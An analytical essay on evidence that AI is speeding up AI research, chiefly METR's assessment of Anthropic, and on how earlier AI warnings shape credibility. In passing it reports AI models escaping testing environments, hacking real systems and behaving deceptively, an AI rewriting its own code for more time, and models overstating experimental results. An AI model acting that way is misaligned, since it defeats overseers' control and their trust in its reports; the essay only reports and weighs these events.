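At the 27% chance from the earlier test, the holder could ask for the data and the inspectors but should not call for a halt. The halt's threshold is further above those of the cheaper measures than the table suggests, because only the additional loss it prevents can justify it. If inspectors would already prevent 20 of the 80 units of loss, a halt prevents only 60 more at a cost of 30, so its threshold is 50% before any allowance for trust.

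Preparation also gives people more time to gather better evidence, as a faster evacuation route does. But a modest request can mislead officials, who may take a call for inspectors as a sign that nothing worse is likely, or train the inspectors and consider the matter closed. If the danger is already far along, the modest measure may prevent almost nothing, and its threshold is then much higher than the table shows.

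The holder can guard against this by giving her thresholds along with her request. She might say that she puts the chance of a doubling at 27%, that this is enough to justify inspectors, and that she would ask for a halt at 50%. Officials and companies who disagree with her 27% may still agree on what should happen at 50%. If the evidence becomes that strong, her request for a halt will look less like a change of mind.

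## What the evidence of AI acceleration can support

People can use a threshold such as 5% or 44% only if they can estimate the probability that AI has sped up AI research by the amount in question. For most of 2026, outsiders had to base that estimate on what the companies chose to tell them. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, gave them better evidence. It provides much stronger support for a warning that progress has sped up than for a warning that its pace has doubled.

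### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the team saw test scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models. Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

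METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine results from many tests into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the analysts' choices, such as their assumption about how hard the tasks are. Suppose one model fails 4% of the tasks in a test and its successor fails 2%. The successor is slightly better if the last few tasks are only slightly harder than the rest, but far better if they are far harder. Anthropic's models have few tasks left to fail on many tests, so the assumption matters a good deal. When METR varied it, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data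 about equally well.

Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, and METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its rivals do, which would be a reason to give the lower figure less weight. Outsiders have little basis for choosing between these explanations, and the first would remove more than half of the apparent speed-up.

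Most of the team still concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks whose results software can grade. They relied partly on evidence that the public can't see. METR said it would not be surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

The cause is less certain than the speed-up. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause. METR thought factors other than AI had mattered in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. One Anthropic researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, but now tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

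The 80% is AI's share of the speed-up, though readers could easily mistake it for an 80% chance that AI is the cause. Even if Anthropic's progress has doubled, a warning that AI doubled it could be wrong. If AI supplied 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have run at 1.2 times the old pace, so AI made it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (2 ÷ 1.2). If Tadepalli is right that AI's share is below half, that factor is at most about 1.3.

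### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to Cotra, it also removed METR's reasons for thinking that AI was the main cause. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, wrote that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. He may well be right, since a list of the bottlenecks that Anthropic had overcome would be useful to anyone facing the same ones.

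The redactions did not change METR's conclusions, because the team had seen what was redacted, but they prevent anyone else from checking it for mistakes. When METR published its graph of index scores, a skeptical forum user redrew it within days to test other explanations. Outsiders cannot do the same with the redacted measures. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

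The limits on access are a different problem because they could have affected the conclusions. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

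It is hard to tell which way Anthropic's interests would push the result. The company was about to sell shares, and rapid progress could attract investors or alarm them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, and evidence of acceleration strengthened his case. The hidden part probably deserves some weight from outsiders because Anthropic is competent, but less than evidence that other experts have had a chance to challenge.

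### How firm a warning the numbers allow

The table turns METR's interval into rough probabilities for particular claims. The percentages are illustrative and are not METR's. The first two columns fit a bell curve to the logarithm of the speed-up, because the interval stretches further above 1.9 than below it. One curve matches both ends of the interval, which puts its middle at 2.05. The other keeps its middle at 1.9 and is wider on the upper side. The last column assumes an 80% chance that the true speed-up is between 1.3 and 3, based on METR's remark that neither value would be surprising.

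| Claim: Anthropic's progress is faster than before by a factor of | Curve matching both ends | Curve centered on 1.9 | Wider range, 1.3 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than 1.5 | 98% | 98% | 80% |
| more than 1.75 | 84% | 75% | 64% |
| more than 2 | 56% | 40% | 48% |
| more than 2.5 | 11% | 8% | 23% |

A holder who announces that progress has more than doubled has roughly a 50% chance of being right. If she says instead that progress is more than one and a half times as fast, her chance is above 90% on METR's interval and about 80% on the wider range. She should therefore ask whether the action she wants depends on progress having doubled. In the last section's invented example, an official needed a 10% chance of a doubling to train inspectors and a 44% chance to halt the research. The chance in all three columns is high enough to justify training the inspectors. Whether it is high enough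 to justify the halt depends on which curve she fits, and that choice is a poor basis for stopping a company's research for a year.

All these percentages assume that the index measures what people care about. If the scores have risen mainly because Anthropic got better at preparing models for tests, every percentage is too high. METR also lacks the long record of past estimates that hurricane forecasters can check, so nobody knows how often intervals like this one contain the true value.

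### Anthropic's threshold from February to November

Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate and AI is a plausible cause. Because "expects" and "plausible" are enough, the threshold requires less proof than most people would want before announcing that AI has doubled the pace of progress. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to give early notice, but it makes the company's statements about the threshold easy to misread.

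In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, relying partly on a survey of how staff used them. METR reviewed the argument in May and criticized the survey's small sample and coarse questions. It also noted that the summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on Anthropic's report alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated research in a key field.

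Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's work a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

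The public wording matched Anthropic's best guess and left out its doubts. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far too small for any existing measure of AI progress to detect. Yet a government official who read "not yet" could reasonably have put the matter aside until the next report. METR judged in November that the public report "overall understates" how much acceleration was happening, and it thought the mid-July models might already have crossed the threshold.

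When Anthropic declared the threshold met on November 10, someone following only its public statements would have seen the answer change from no to yes in three months. The private estimates suggest a much smaller change, from slightly under 2 to about 2. A yes-or-no threshold can make gradual progress look sudden, and so can a warning that relies on the date of the announcement.

Anthropic relied more on expectation than on observation, so a newspaper that reported "Anthropic measures a doubling" would be presenting a forecast as a measurement. The forecast may be good, since Anthropic knows more than anyone about the models it is training. But Anthropic removed forecasts, among other things, from METR's report, so outsiders can't tell how well founded this one is.

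### When people feel faster than they are

In October, Anthropic employees used emoji reactions in informal polls to estimate how much faster the company's best internal model made their work. The average estimate was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and its own earlier research supports that caution.

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). But Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research* that the programmers thought AI had made them faster.

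The AI tools of early 2025 are long out of date, so we can't infer from this slowdown how AI affects the speed of work at Anthropic now. But people's misjudgment of their own speed is still relevant, because the employees who answered the polls had no better way of knowing how long their work would have taken without AI.

Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. METR (2026) reports results for 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI now cut the time taken by 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new recruits, the cut was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out the possibility that AI had no effect.

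By then, many programmers did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, and one finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people pickier. Some programmers left an AI agent working on one task while they did another, which made it unclear how long each task took.

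A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if programmers withhold tasks from it. Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts the time by 5% on 70 of them and by 90% on the other 30, saving about 30% overall. If the programmer keeps those 30 out of the trial, METR will measure a saving of 5%.

METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but that its data was only very weak evidence of how much. Bowley complained that people were nevertheless citing the 18% estimate as a finding. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) put the result a little more strongly than the full account, saying that the new data suggested "material acceleration" before calling the method unreliable. Anyone who passes on a weak result should expect others to drop the qualifications, and should put the most important one in the same sentence as the number.

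Even if Anthropic's employees work 12 times as fast, its models don't improve 12 times as fast. In Cotra's simple model, progress in algorithms speeds up by the square root of the speed-up in researchers' labor, so it would be about 3.5 times as fast. If better algorithms normally supply half of all progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, overall progress becomes about 2.2 times as fast. That is close to METR's estimate, although polls this loose add little support to it. In the same model, researchers who worked twice as fast would speed up overall progress by only about 20%.

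Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from the amount of code instead. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' total output, assuming that a line of code was worth as much as before. That assumption is easy to doubt, because AI can write long code for a job a person would have done in a few lines. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

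### Tuned tests, larger models and short trends

Test scores don't depend on how fast people feel, but they can still mislead. A company can train its models on tasks that resemble the tests, which raises scores more than general ability. If a company did more of this after October 2025 than before, its index would accelerate even if its models kept improving at the old pace on everything else.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. METR noted early in 2026 that models could already do nearly all of the tasks in its main set, which it had just extended. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. A holder's estimate may therefore become less precise as the danger grows.

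Another possibility is that scores jumped once and then kept rising at the old pace. During the year METR studied, Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than its earlier Opus models. Larger models usually do better, but a company can't introduce a new size every few months. By Anthropic's measurements, Mythos Preview scored almost 6 points above the earlier trend, while Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored about 1 point above it.

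Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.) The unreleased models are evidence against that explanation, because they kept rising quickly after the jump and raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. However, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum posts with the redrawn graphs, found that a jump followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fits the data well. If that is right, a warning that progress had sped up by "more than 1.5 times" would be correct, but a warning of "more than double" would be a false alarm.

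Progress has also sped up before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI found that the best score across all developers on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. The speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a speed-up in three of four measures, but several different curves fitted each one well, so it could not settle on a growth rate. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so Anthropic's recent speed-up comes on top of most of this earlier one. If Anthropic had discovered in late 2025 another technique as useful as reasoning, its scores might look much as they do now. METR thinks AI is the better explanation, but readers can't see its reasons.

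Adding companies' results together can show an acceleration that no single company has experienced. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the example of the leading AI companies' combined revenue, which, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. Suppose one company earns $9 billion and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Similarly, the performance of the best AI model will rise faster when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

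### Contrary evidence from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI

METR studied only Anthropic, and another leading developer has reported a different result. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index rose at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organizational investment.

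In late November, one of Google DeepMind's leaders seemed to take a different view from the company's October report. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. He may have been using the term loosely, or AI's contribution may have grown that autumn, when the company was releasing models quickly. For the period it covers, the October report deserves more weight than his interview remark because it gave measurements. But in both cases the company was describing its own work, and no outsider has examined Google DeepMind as METR examined Anthropic.

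If the October report is accurate, someone with evidence from Anthropic can't assume that the whole industry has sped up, and a company can hand most of its code-writing to AI without getting faster overall. The most useful warning would name the company the evidence came from and say that at least one rival has reported no speed-up.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models can do original research by themselves by asking two of them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated the results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they already knew of the method, so their results are poor evidence that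 they can invent one.

This is good evidence against the claim that AI can already replace AI researchers, at least for the models Epoch AI tested. It is weaker evidence against METR's estimate, because a model that can't invent a training method may still save a person days of programming. METR likewise found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this might come soon. Given the overstated write-ups, a holder also needs to check any reports that AI wrote about its own experiments against the raw results.

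### Cotra's case for alarm

Cotra called the same public report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She starts from an estimate that researchers' labor has to speed up by a factor of 4 to 9 for overall progress to double. She argues that faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and that Anthropic can't hire people much faster than before, so AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at its new pace. She thinks that after several months the necessary speed-up in labor may be about 10, as if a researcher lived through ten days for every day that passes outside, though she considers the figure very uncertain.

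Better AI speeds up the researchers, who then build better AI sooner, and that AI speeds them up further. What she calls a naive extrapolation of this loop leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Most outside researchers had expected it to take much longer.

Cotra notes that a factor of 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 from Anthropic's staff polls. This is some support, but her number comes from a simplified model and Anthropic's from emoji votes, so they could easily agree by chance. The larger uncertainty is whether AI's help grows faster than research gets harder. If a factor of 9 is enough to double progress today, it might take 12 next year. Under the same simple model, progress would then be about 2.9 times the old pace if better models had raised the factor to 30, but only about 1.9 times if they had raised it to 10. We can't tell today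 which of these will happen, and the difference between them matters more than whether the present figure is 1.8 or 2.1.

Readers also had different expectations before the report. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz, so METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up should have changed his mind substantially. Mowshowitz had already expected rapid acceleration and changed his views little. An official who hears both express worry in November should not treat their warnings as independent evidence, because both were reacting to the same report.

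Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the finding that bears most directly on Cotra's extrapolation, but Anthropic redacted the details, and Cotra had not seen the unredacted report when she wrote. Someone who has seen it might be able to justify a warning about next year that outsiders could not, or might know of a reason why the acceleration will fade.

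## How past AI warnings have affected the credibility of new ones

People who hear warnings that AI is speeding up AI research have been hearing alarming statements about AI since at least 2019. At a conference in December 2024, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that people were starting to discount predictions of catastrophe because companies kept releasing new systems and the world did not end. If he was right, someone with sound evidence could be disbelieved because of other people's warnings. In the tornado studies a single agency gave all the warnings, whereas companies, campaigners, forecasters and individual employees have all raised alarms about AI. One group's mistakes can damage another's credibility only if the audience treats them as a single source.

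### What the main warnings said

Few of the best-known warnings made a claim that anyone can check yet.

| Warning | What it said | Could anyone check it? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-2, February 2019 | People might misuse a text generator, for instance to spread misinformation | Yes, by looking for misuse | OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse and released the full model that November |
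| Pause letter, March 2023 | Laboratories should stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | No, it was a request | Open |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | No, it gave no date or probability | Open |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2023 | AI could become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years | Yes, by 2043 | The period he named begins in 2028 |
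| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | A scenario in which AI greatly speeds up AI research in 2027 | Yes, it dates many steps | Somewhat behind schedule, main events not yet due |
| Laboratory employees' letter, July 2026 | The US government should support tools for pacing AI development | No, it was a request | Open |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | People building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | The belief, yes; the danger, not until about 2030 | Colleagues confirmed the belief |

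OpenAI first published only a small version of GPT-2, a program that continued any text a user gave it, then released larger versions in stages while it looked for misuse. It had mainly warned of misinformation and similar abuse, not catastrophe, and machine-written spam did become common a few years later with better models. The warning is better described as premature than false, though people still cite it as a false alarm about a dangerous AI.

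The two open letters of 2023 and the letter of July 2026 asked for precautions, and asking for a precaution against an unlikely disaster is not the same as predicting it. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed the 2026 letter, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed testing environment.

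Calls for AI controls can damage the credibility of warnings if they set the threshold too low. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy organization, proposed strict controls on models that took as few as 10^23 calculations to train, although companies had already released models that took more without any disaster.

The closest thing to a clear failed forecast is a story Newport tells in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months from runaway recursive self-improvement. The engineer was wrong, if Newport remembers the story correctly, but is unnamed and seems not to have published the claim.

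Any tally of extinction warnings can contain only false alarms and unresolved cases, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. Acceleration warnings don't have this problem, since people would still be around to measure the pace of progress.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027* comes closest of these to an acceleration warning with a date. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published it in April 2025 as a detailed story with numerical forecasts. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the story's writers, summarizes the forecast that AI agents would improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, and that in 2027 coding agents would become good enough to speed up AI research substantially. The story then splits into two endings, and in one AI destroys humanity.

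The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have since moved both later and earlier. Around the end of 2025 they put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Kokotajlo also forecast a related and demanding milestone, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than lose AI's help with software. His median was late 2029, meaning that he thought the true date equally likely to fall before or after it. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved that median to mid 2028. *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the project, tracked three authors' dates for a similar milestone. All three moved later during 2025, and two moved earlier again in early 2026.

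Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, an event set in April 2027, two years after publication, would happen between about July 2027 and February 2028. The project was grading its own work, but this is a good result for such a specific forecast. The claim about AI research also looks sound so far, since METR guessed that AI accounted for most of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic by October 2026.

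*AI 2027* could hurt its authors' credibility if 2027 is uneventful, because many readers will remember only the title and count it as a false alarm. Kokotajlo wrote in a post that the Irish Examiner quoted that "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published", so he already thought the year in the title was probably too early. His co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that an AI's exact goal is so hard to predict that any particular guess will probably be wrong. The authors have also clarified that their forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. That condition is reasonable, but it will sound like an excuse to anyone who first hears of it in 2028.

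### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted a seven-message thread on X. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and worked on training models, not on safety. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. Several colleagues confirmed what he had said about their beliefs, which was the part of his warning that anyone could check immediately. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that the company had no plan clearly on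 track to prevent this, as Fortune (2026) reports. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

In *I Agree With Jacob*, a software developer who writes as paddo (2026) points out that Hubinger's 10% is a belief rather than a measurement. Like other low probabilities, it is also hard to test. At about 1% a year, there would be about a 99% chance of a quiet 2027 even if his estimate were exactly right.

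Coxon's first message had 169 million views by September 13. Lichtenberg compares it with two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's message on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. The drop in views from Leike's message to Sharma's is consistent with a cry-wolf effect. But if repeated alarms simply wore people out, Coxon's message should have drawn fewer views than either.

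Politicians of both parties responded within two days. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who has pressed for America to beat China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the companies of a "blind race". But paddo notes that Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to pause AI development before Coxon wrote anything. Sanders and a colleague in the House introduced a bill that month, and it has not become law, as Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). The 169 million views also include people who dismissed the message, because a view means only that it appeared on somebody's screen.

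Coxon had advantages that Leike and Sharma lacked. Public opinion had turned against data centers in February and March 2026. By September, Lichtenberg reports, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about their electricity rates. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic had also announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Coxon's senior colleagues then backed him in public. By paddo's account, the Wall Street Journal also published an exclusive article quoting him 18 minutes before the thread appeared, which suggests an arrangement with the press.

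All of these changed between February and September, so comparing Sharma with Coxon can't show which one mattered most. The comparison is still evidence against the idea that earlier warnings had left the public unable to respond.

### Availability cascades

A warning can also spread widely for reasons that have little to do with its merits. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for a chain reaction in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind, so as a frightening message spreads, the danger it describes seems more likely to more people, who pass the message on. Politicians then hear about it from voters and find it risky to dismiss. This can happen without new evidence, whether or not the claim is true. Lichtenberg concludes that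 the size of Coxon's audience does not make his claim more credible than Sharma's.

A related process, the information cascade, can occur even when everyone reasons well. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each person's own reading of the evidence is right 70% of the time. The first two people each rely on their own reading and endorse the claim. Even if a third person reads the evidence the other way, she has two signs in favor and one against, so she sensibly endorses it too. Everyone after her is in the same position. A million endorsements may therefore contain no more information than the first two. If the claim is false, there is a 9% chance (30% of 30%) that the first two people both misread the evidence and everyone else follows them.

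A third explanation is more favorable to Coxon. Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade, in which people reveal beliefs they already held because others have made it safe to do so. If so, Hubinger's reply is real evidence of what Anthropic's staff think. But these beliefs were already fairly public. More than 1,100 laboratory employees had signed the July letter, and Axios notes that Amodei had been giving similar warnings for years.

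Many Americans were already worried about AI before September, so an availability cascade that month can't explain why so many were worried. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 adults told the polling company YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). A cascade may explain why the worry suddenly filled the news. If so, the attention could fade as quickly, and a holder who times a warning to it may find that few people still care a month later.

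### The charge of hype

The critics' best argument holds even if the warnings are sincere. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, accepts that the risks may be real but argues that talking about them also advertises the product, because an AI that could wipe out civilization sounds capable of handling office email. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares when Coxon resigned. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of rogue AI bring the companies publicity and impress investors, and that the environmental harm the companies cause is the greater threat.

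*Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) makes the argument closest to the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Jones complains of "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology's power. He says journalists repeat round numbers such as 10% without asking for evidence, while the companies that supply the numbers keep their data secret. He thinks this dulls people's judgment until they can't tell a catastrophe from the run-up to a share sale, and draws attention away from copyright theft, bias and environmental damage. He still counts attacks by rogue AI on critical infrastructure among the serious risks that the exaggeration obscures.

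Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, objects that the industry has set the terms of the debate and that reporters assume the people who build AI must know best what it will do. This is a strong objection to the extinction figures, because being good at training models doesn't make someone good at forecasting human extinction. Other specialists may also disagree with those figures. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that a University College London team surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, whose answers suggested they were not concerned. Ball's objection is much weaker against a claim about how fast research is going inside one company, because the company's employees are best placed to know and researchers elsewhere can't see it.

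Jones wrote on October 8 that there was no evidence of recursive self-improvement. He was right in the strict sense of the term, which is AI that designs its successor without human help. But Anthropic's August report had already given some evidence of acceleration, and METR's assessment soon added more, though neither supports a 10% chance of extinction.

Defenders of the warnings reply that few specific predictions of AI catastrophe from credible people have failed. Several of the failures on Jones's list were promises rather than false alarms. Bill Gates said spam would disappear within two years, and Elon Musk said a person would walk on Mars within ten. Such failures are good reasons to doubt technology executives' forecasts. But most of the people who warned never gave a date by which their warnings could be proved wrong, which weakens the reply.

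A claim is less informative when whoever makes it has a motive to exaggerate, though it may still be true. Suppose an observer puts the chance of some danger at 10%, and a company that gains from seeming powerful would warn of it 90% of the time if it were real and 80% if it were not. The company's warning should raise the observer's estimate only to 11%. Now suppose an employee who would lose money by speaking would warn 20% of the time if the danger were real and 2% if it were not. A warning from one employee, chosen in advance, should raise the estimate to 53%. But if a large company had 100 such employees who decided independently, there would be an 87% chance of at least one warning even if the danger were not real, so a warning from just one of them means little unless colleagues support it.

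Coxon did lose money by speaking. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He kept his OpenAI shares, though, and their value might also rise if people came to believe that AI is extremely powerful.

Warning about the dangers of one's own product is an unusual way to advertise it. Companies have more often stressed the dangers of a rival's product, as Thomas Edison did with alternating current. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) argues that bleak predictions help AI companies raise money but frighten their customers, and cites a poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively. The charge that AI warnings are hype is therefore more convincing for what companies tell investors than for what they tell everyone else.

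Recent public opinion offers little support for the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Opposition to data centers grew in the same year as the alarms about rogue AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 52% of Americans worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Present harms might have received even more attention without the warnings, but nobody has shown that.

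### Which warnings people believe

Americans seem able to believe AI is dangerous without trusting the people who warn about it. In the same Quinnipiac University Poll, published three weeks after Coxon's resignation, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These figures add up to 147%, so at least 47% must have given both answers. Distrust may increase the concern, because people who think a company's leaders are reckless have more reason to fear what they are building. Low trust is therefore a poor measure of how much weight people give to a company's warnings about itself.

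The polls do not show that Coxon changed many minds. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports a September result ten points above YouGov's figure from the year before, but pollsters word such questions differently. Opinion barely moved on whether AI will do more harm than good in daily life, a question Quinnipiac University Poll had also asked in March. Beliefs also do not necessarily change what people do. In the YouGov survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

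Focus groups provide some evidence of how a warning's source affects its credibility. The research firm Engagious ran two rounds with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026, described in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). The first script cited warnings from Musk, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its testing environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and the future dangers no longer seemed implausible to them.

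This suggests that a concrete event persuades people who are not persuaded by a famous name. But the firm changed other parts of the script at the same time, including adding an admission that the dangers sounded like science fiction, and focus groups are too small to measure an effect. In the firm's first round of focus groups, participants supported six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So a holder who wants inspectors may not need to convince the public that AI could end the world.

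*The Lemoine Effect*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the danger of superintelligence, argues that the most easily alarmed person always raises an alarm first and too early. Others rightly dismiss it, the page argues, and the subject is then hard to raise again even when the technology has caught up. The effect is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for saying that a chatbot was sentient. The page lists early signs that it says the world ignored, such as an AI system that tried to rewrite its own code to get more time for a task.

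That could well have happened to some concerns, including the one about sentience, but it did not happen to the fear of AI escaping human control. People were mostly unconcerned by the early signs, but they took the escapes of summer 2026 seriously once a model had broken into real computers. The theory allows for this, since it holds that only a much more blatant sign would have a major effect. It is more worrying for acceleration, because faster research may never produce an event as vivid as a break-in.

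There are signs of weariness among journalists who cover AI every day. Forlini (2026) opened her article on Coxon with "Another day, another doomsday AI post", and complained that he had not said what people were supposed to do. Her reaction is closer to alarm fatigue than to disbelief, and a warning that included a specific request would address part of her complaint.

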